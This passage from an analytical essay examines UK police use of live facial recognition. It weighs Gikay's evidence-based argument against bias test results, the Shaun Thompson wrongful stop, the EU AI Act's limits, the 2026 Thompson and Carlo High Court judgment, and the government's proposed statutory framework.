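The results for a retrospective system were much worse. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software that police across the UK use to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images. This software comes from a different company, Cognitec. When the right person was in the database, it returned a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). But it also produced false matches, and DIGIT, a technology news site, gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for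 Black people. These rates came from a lower setting than the one police used, according to the press report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office acknowledged that at the operational setting too, the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". It has bought a replacement and asked for an inspection.

This shows a weakness in waiting for evidence of harm, though it doesn't show that LFR is biased, because the software is different. Police had been able to run these searches since 2013, but the Home Office did not commission the test until late 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces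 lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, made a similar point (APCC, 2025). It stressed that the finding applied only to this algorithm, but criticised the police for using it without adequate safeguards. It had seen no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, and attributed this more to luck than to design. Under Gikay's test, the lack of a known victim would count against major reform, although the bias was real and the regulator had not known about it.

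### Recent deployments and the stop of Shaun Thompson

The Metropolitan Police now gets far better LFR results than it did in its trials. POST reports that in 2024–25 the force's system, with a threshold of 0.6, produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true and ten were false. The alerts led to 962 arrests. False alerts made up about 0.5% of all alerts and 0.0003% of faces scanned, which implies that the force scanned roughly three million faces. Big Brother Watch's figure of 85% is therefore a poor guide to current performance by either measure.

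According to the force's annual report, eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate for any group, and comparing groups would also require knowing the ethnic make-up of the crowds. But Mansfield found the same pattern at lower thresholds, and it is a good reason to keep testing.

In the 2023 article, Gikay wrote that nobody had reported an "alarming" British case of wrongful arrest or abusive treatment after a facial recognition error. He had stronger evidence from the United States, where police in New Jersey jailed Nijeer Parks, a Black man, for 11 days after a false match. He suggested that lower policing standards and private prisons could partly explain such cases. He also noted that American police had used retrospective systems.

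In February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station after an LFR system wrongly matched him to someone on a watchlist. Thompson, a Black man, was on his way home from volunteering with a group that tries to protect young people from knife crime. By his account, the officers held him for more than 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them identification. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the force's LFR policy in the case that the High Court decided in April 2026.

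Officers did not arrest Thompson, so his case is much less serious than Parks's. It is still the kind of evidence Gikay asked for, and both human checks on the alert failed. British police had wrongly stopped people because of LFR before Thompson. In 2022, Gikay wrote that the Metropolitan Police had targeted the wrong person eight times between February 2020 and July 2022, while making nine arrests. His 2023 article mentioned the arrests again but left out the eight mistakes.

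One bad stop does not show that such treatment is common, and ten false alerts in a year suggest that it isn't. The stop would support better training and clearer rules for stops more than a ban.

### Harm that nobody records

Gikay's evidence test works reasonably well for wrongful stops, because police can count them, but badly for chilling effects, because someone who stays away from a demonstration to avoid the cameras does not appear in any deployment record.

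Surveys can provide some evidence. Fussey and Murray cite one of 1,092 Londoners in which 57% found police use of LFR acceptable, including 66% of people over 55 but only 45% of those aged 16 to 24. But the survey measured approval, and people who disapprove of the cameras can still go to a protest. Researchers could compare attendance at similar events with and without LFR, but they would struggle to separate its effect from those of the weather, the event's cause and other policing. The covert deployments that Gikay recommends would make the comparison even harder, since people would not know which events to avoid.

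Avoiding the cameras can also attract police attention. During the first Romford deployment, an officer photographed someone who seemed to be avoiding the cameras, and police arrested that person. Fussey and Murray point out that a researcher would treat avoidance as a refusal to take part, while a police officer may treat it as suspicious. People who know this are less free to avoid the system than the warning signs suggest.

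Gikay and opponents of LFR also disagree about when harm begins. For Gikay, it begins when an officer stops the wrong person, but under Article 8 the interference begins with the scan. An opponent can therefore count 4.6 million interferences in 2024, while Gikay would count a small number of wrongful stops, and more data would not settle which of these to count.

Gikay is right to ask for some evidence, since an untested fear of surveillance could justify banning almost any police technology. But he relaxes the requirement for protests, where he would accept legal restrictions if people considered the chilling effect "real and imminent". Restricting LFR based on a judgement about risk, without proof of harm, seems sensible where it would hinder policing little. At the Cardiff defence exhibition, for example, the police would have lost only one alert, which led to no action, if they had not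 used LFR.

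## Police policy or Act of Parliament

People who want similar limits on LFR can disagree about who should write them. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Liberty, the campaign group that supported Bridges, argue that LFR needs its own statute. In 2023, Gikay thought police policies, codes and secondary legislation would be enough.

### Why some want a statute

In February 2026, campaign groups responded to a government consultation on new legislation. Their submissions included Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) and Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Big Brother Watch complained that facial recognition had spread across police forces and companies without specific legislation.

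Police forces rely on their common law power to gather information when they use LFR. They need a statutory power to take someone's fingerprints or a DNA swab, because those methods are physically intrusive. The High Court held in Bridges that the common law was enough for LFR because it is not physically intrusive. Yet the same judges compared a facial template to a fingerprint when they decided that LFR interfered with private life. Supporters of a statute can reasonably ask why Parliament should control the taking of fingerprints but leave LFR to the police.

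A force can also change its own policy at any time. The Metropolitan Police replaced its LFR policy less than four months after Thompson and Carlo sued. The new rules were clearer, but the force could loosen them just as quickly without Parliament's approval. And a force's policy binds only that force. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants legislation to cover every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local authorities, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions.

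None of this makes police policies unlawful, and a statute could be vaguer than a good policy. For example, an Act that only told police to use LFR proportionately would add little to Article 8. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list in June 2026 of what they considered the minimum human rights protections for the new law.

### The EU's rules

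The EU has written much more detailed legislation. The AI Act covers LFR under the term "real-time remote biometric identification". In 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban police from using it in public, except for three purposes:

- finding specific victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a terrorist attack, or a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety
- finding or prosecuting suspects in crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years and could justify a European Arrest Warrant.

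Police would have had to weigh the harm they hoped to prevent against the effects on everyone's rights. They would also have needed approval from a court or an independent administrative body before each use or, in urgent cases, during or after it.

Gikay defended this text in 2022, when 12 organisations were pressing for an unconditional ban. He argued that it already worked like human rights law because police had to have a narrow purpose and prove that LFR was necessary, and someone independent decided whether they had. The European Parliament nevertheless voted for a complete ban in June 2023.

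The final Act, which became law in 2024, is a compromise. Article 5 keeps the ban as the general rule, with narrower exceptions than the Commission had proposed. Police can search for missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, but not for victims of other crimes. They can search for a suspect only if the offence is on a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and terrorism, and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

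Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, police can use LFR only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically targeting. That would rule out most of a catch-all watchlist like the one in Queen Street. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The Act doesn't itself authorise any force to use LFR. Member states must pass a national law to allow it, and they can set stricter limits or keep a total ban.

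Gikay published his *Cambridge Law Journal* article after the European Parliament's vote but before the compromise was final. He still treated the Commission's 2021 text as a "valuable source of insight". He used its list of purposes as a model for limiting LFR to cases involving certain crimes or vulnerable people. His emergency procedure for covert LFR also resembles the Commission's, although he cites British surveillance law for it. But he left out the Commission's strongest safeguard, independent approval of every deployment, overt or covert.

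That November, Gikay argued in a blog post that the EU should learn from British practice. EU countries had not allowed LFR, he said, so they could not know whether it caused harm. British police had used it for seven years "without a single instance of wrongful arrest or abuse", under human rights laws similar to the EU's. He also cited a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in which 70% of respondents thought police should be able to use facial recognition in criminal investigations. He noted that in 2021 at least 17 American state legislatures had rejected bills to ban it.

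Some of this evidence was weak. Gikay credited the technology with a reported 450 arrests in South Wales by 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the 37 arrests or other disposals that the High Court mentioned in Bridges. The larger figure may include retrospective searches. Gikay also wrote that there had been no abuse, but three months later officers stopped Shaun Thompson.

Gikay also objected to a reported five-year minimum sentence because it would exclude crimes such as fraud and money laundering. The final threshold is lower, but neither crime is on the list. The EU could still relax these rules if limited use goes well, much as American environmental regulators did in his example of incrementalism.

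### The Thompson and Carlo judgment

In Britain, the High Court upheld a Metropolitan Police policy on 21 April 2026, when it dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

The case had begun in May 2024 as a challenge to the policy in force when officers stopped Thompson after the system confused him with his brother. The force had already decided to review that policy. It accepted that parts were unclear and might make its approach look more permissive than it was. It published a replacement on 11 September 2024, and later settled the original claim and paid Thompson. He and Carlo then challenged only the new policy, so no court ruled on the old one.

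Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy breached the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. All three arguments depended on whether the policy left officers so much discretion that it did not count as law. They accepted that the police had the power to use LFR and had published a comprehensible policy, and they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate.

The judges said that broad discretion is lawful unless it allows arbitrary decisions, and compared two stop-and-search powers. The European Court of Human Rights had condemned a counter-terrorism power because officers could stop anyone on a hunch. The UK Supreme Court had accepted a power aimed at knife crime because police had to have reasonable grounds to use it, limit it to a defined area and period, and record their reasons.

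The Metropolitan Police's policy allows LFR in three situations:

- at crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots
- to protect major events and critical national infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place.

Thompson and Carlo focused on crime hotspots. William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, described on the media law blog Inforrm how these work. The force divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. Hexagons with crime rates in the top 25% for the local command area count as hotspots. The policy allows five categories of people on the watchlist for a hotspot and ties them to types of offence or court orders.

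The force can also use "operational experience" to identify hotspots, a basis Thompson and Carlo thought too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not an officer's instinct. Senior officers must authorise deployments, and each one needs a proportionality assessment that covers whether the deployment might deter lawful protest. According to the Divisional Court's press summary, these rules resolved the "who" and "where" questions that South Wales Police had left open in Bridges.

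Thompson and Carlo also argued that police could in practice deploy LFR in almost any crowded part of London. The judges refused to admit reports on this from the pair's expert, because how widely police could use LFR did not determine whether the policy was lawful. They also pointed out that the number of passers-by isn't a criterion, and that many busy places are not hotspots. But if the 25% rule refers to the number of hexagons, about a quarter of every command area will always qualify, even in the safest parts of London. The rule prevents arbitrary choices without greatly restricting where police can use LFR.

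### What the judgment left undecided

Page lists several questions that the judges did not answer, mostly because Thompson and Carlo had not raised them:

- **Necessity.** The judges did not decide whether the force needed to use LFR, or needed to look for every type of offender its policy covers.
- **Discrimination.** The policy says that authorising officers "should consider" the effect on protected groups. Page doubts that this would prevent police from choosing locations in a racially discriminatory way. Thompson and Carlo did not bring a claim under the equality duty, on which Bridges had won.
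- **Repeated watchlists.** The judges accepted that the force may have used the same watchlist at two locations, but this concerned how officers applied the policy, which was not at issue.
- **Permanent cameras.** The force had recently installed a fixed system in Croydon, south London. The judges declined to speculate about where that might lead.

Page reported in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal, so the judgment may not be the last word.

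The judgment does support an important part of Gikay's argument. Under existing law, a single force's published policy can make LFR "in accordance with the law" without a dedicated Act. But Article 8 also requires proportionality, which the judges did not assess. They also upheld the policy only after the force had rewritten it, and the force had admitted that parts of the previous version were unclear. Flexible rules made the policy easy to correct, but Thompson had already been through a distressing stop by then.

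The judgment does not support Gikay's case for covert deployment. Holgate and Farbey took into account that the force was not using LFR covertly when they considered how precise the rules had to be. They also quoted an earlier European ruling that the risk of arbitrary decisions is obvious when officials exercise a power in secret. A policy for covert LFR would probably need to be more precise than the one they approved.

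### Gikay's position in 2026

Gikay had accepted the need for an Act of Parliament before the judgment. In his 2023 article, he had treated a new statute as a last resort. On 12 January 2026, he responded to the government's consultation by recommending primary legislation containing general principles, safeguards and oversight, with the details left to regulations, codes and local policies. He presents this as consistent with his earlier work, and cites the 2023 article for the point that Article 8 allows a mixture of statute and lower-level rules. He doesn't explain why he now favoured a statute he had thought unnecessary. The government had already proposed a new framework, so he may simply have been trying to influence its contents.

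The submission also develops his idea of reserving LFR for serious crime into a four-part rule:

1. Police could use facial recognition to find vulnerable people, such as missing children, regardless of how serious the harm was.
2. Otherwise, they would have to be addressing a serious harm, judged by factors such as the offence, its frequency, the urgency of the threat and the number of victims.
3. Offences punishable only by a fine or a short prison sentence would not normally justify LFR, but police could include minor offenders if the main purpose of the deployment was to address serious crime.
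4. An independent body could authorise exceptions.

This is more precise than the article, but Gikay still doesn't say what counts as a short sentence. His main example is a public order offence with a maximum of six months, so it is unclear how he would treat offences with maximums between that and the EU's four years. The third part could also create a loophole. The Queen Street watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime among 919 names. A regulator that looked at the numbers would probably conclude that serious crime was not the main purpose, but one that relied on the force's stated aim might allow the deployment.

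Gikay argues that without such a threshold, police would be unlikely to satisfy the Bridges ruling on who can go on a watchlist. The April judgment makes this doubtful. Holgate and Farbey noted that Bridges had asked for a restriction to "serious criminals at large", and that neither court had considered it necessary. The courts had also not required reasonable suspicion that wanted people might be at the location. Gikay's threshold is still a sensible way to keep LFR proportionate.

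He also relies on a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, a nationally representative sample from England and Wales. Support for LFR varied with the crime:

| Purpose | Respondents who found LFR acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Terrorism and murder | 88–89% |
| Sexual violence | 87% |
| Violent crime causing injury | 84% |
| Fraud | 57% |
| Antisocial behaviour | 56% |

Gikay suggests the last figure may mean the public doesn't see LFR as proportionate for low-level crime. The figures do show that people care how serious an offence is, but a majority still accepted LFR for antisocial behaviour, so they are poor evidence that the public wants to rule out that use. They are also somewhat at odds with the priority he gave to financial crime in 2023, because respondents were hardly more willing to accept LFR for fraud than for antisocial behaviour.

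Gikay would have superintendents continue to approve most deployments, since he sees no evidence that this works badly. Police would need independent approval only to use LFR for an offence the rules normally exclude. This is stricter than his 2023 proposal for overt LFR, which left approval entirely to the police, but much weaker than the EU's rule or his own position in 2022.

He also wants a single independent regulator for police use of these technologies. It would set standards, inspect forces and handle all complaints about deployments, including those that involve data protection. At present, he says, the Information Commissioner cannot resolve a dispute about whether a force followed its authorisation procedure, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner should not rule on data protection. The new body could also require systems to be independently tested before deployment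 and regularly recertified, which would partly fill the gap in standards for developers that he identified in 2023.

A regulator limited to law enforcement fits Gikay's preference for sectoral rules, and so does his view that the new Act should not cover companies, local authorities or the intelligence services. He still opposes bans, wants rules the government can adapt quickly, and asks for evidence from real deployments.

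Gikay does not include his proposal to use LFR mainly in secret in the submission. He mentions covert operations only to say that those of the intelligence services fall outside the consultation. But he doesn't withdraw the idea, and he may still support covert police use. He recommends that forces publish information about deployments within a reasonable time afterwards, which is compatible with his earlier view that police needn't help suspects avoid the cameras.

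### The government's plans

The government announced its own plans on 4 November 2026. Ministers said in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that they intended to introduce a statutory framework for law enforcement and other public bodies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the existing rules as a "vast patchwork".

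Several of the plans resemble Gikay's proposals. This is not evidence that he influenced them, because the consultation had suggested a single regulator, more senior authorisation for some uses and rules against bias before he responded.

| Gikay's proposals | The government's plans |
| --- | --- |
| An Act for general principles, with details in codes and regulations | A statutory framework and a new legal code of practice for police |
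| LFR only where people on the watchlist are reasonably likely to be | A specific law limiting it to areas where officers believe wanted people could be present |
| Minor offences normally excluded | Use must be proportionate; no offence threshold in the announcement |
| Independent approval for normally excluded offences | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| One independent regulator with enforcement powers | One independent regulator, which could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology |
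| Independent testing | Rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender or race |
| Law enforcement only | Other public bodies too, with a separate code for companies |
| Mainly covert use to find suspects (2023 only) | Support for "overt surveillance technologies" |

Depending on how Parliament worded it, Gikay's proposal for locations could be stricter than the Metropolitan Police's current policy, which allows LFR at a hotspot because of the area's crime rate. In a large city, officers could nearly always believe that a wanted person "could" be present, so Gikay's proposed wording, "reasonably likely", would be a stronger limit.

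The government is also expanding LFR before the new rules exist. It has invested £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales. It says that a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. Without a comparison with similar areas, the fall in crime can't be attributed to the cameras. The pilot is also relevant to Gikay's 2023 argument that human rights law would probably prevent a permanent national network. Croydon is only one area, but police have begun to install fixed cameras and no court has yet ruled on them.

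William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had seen forces use LFR in different ways and thought national rules could make practice more consistent. But he said the government had not explained how it would measure necessity and proportionality, whether the regulator would have enough resources, or which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. He expected these details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet laid before Parliament.
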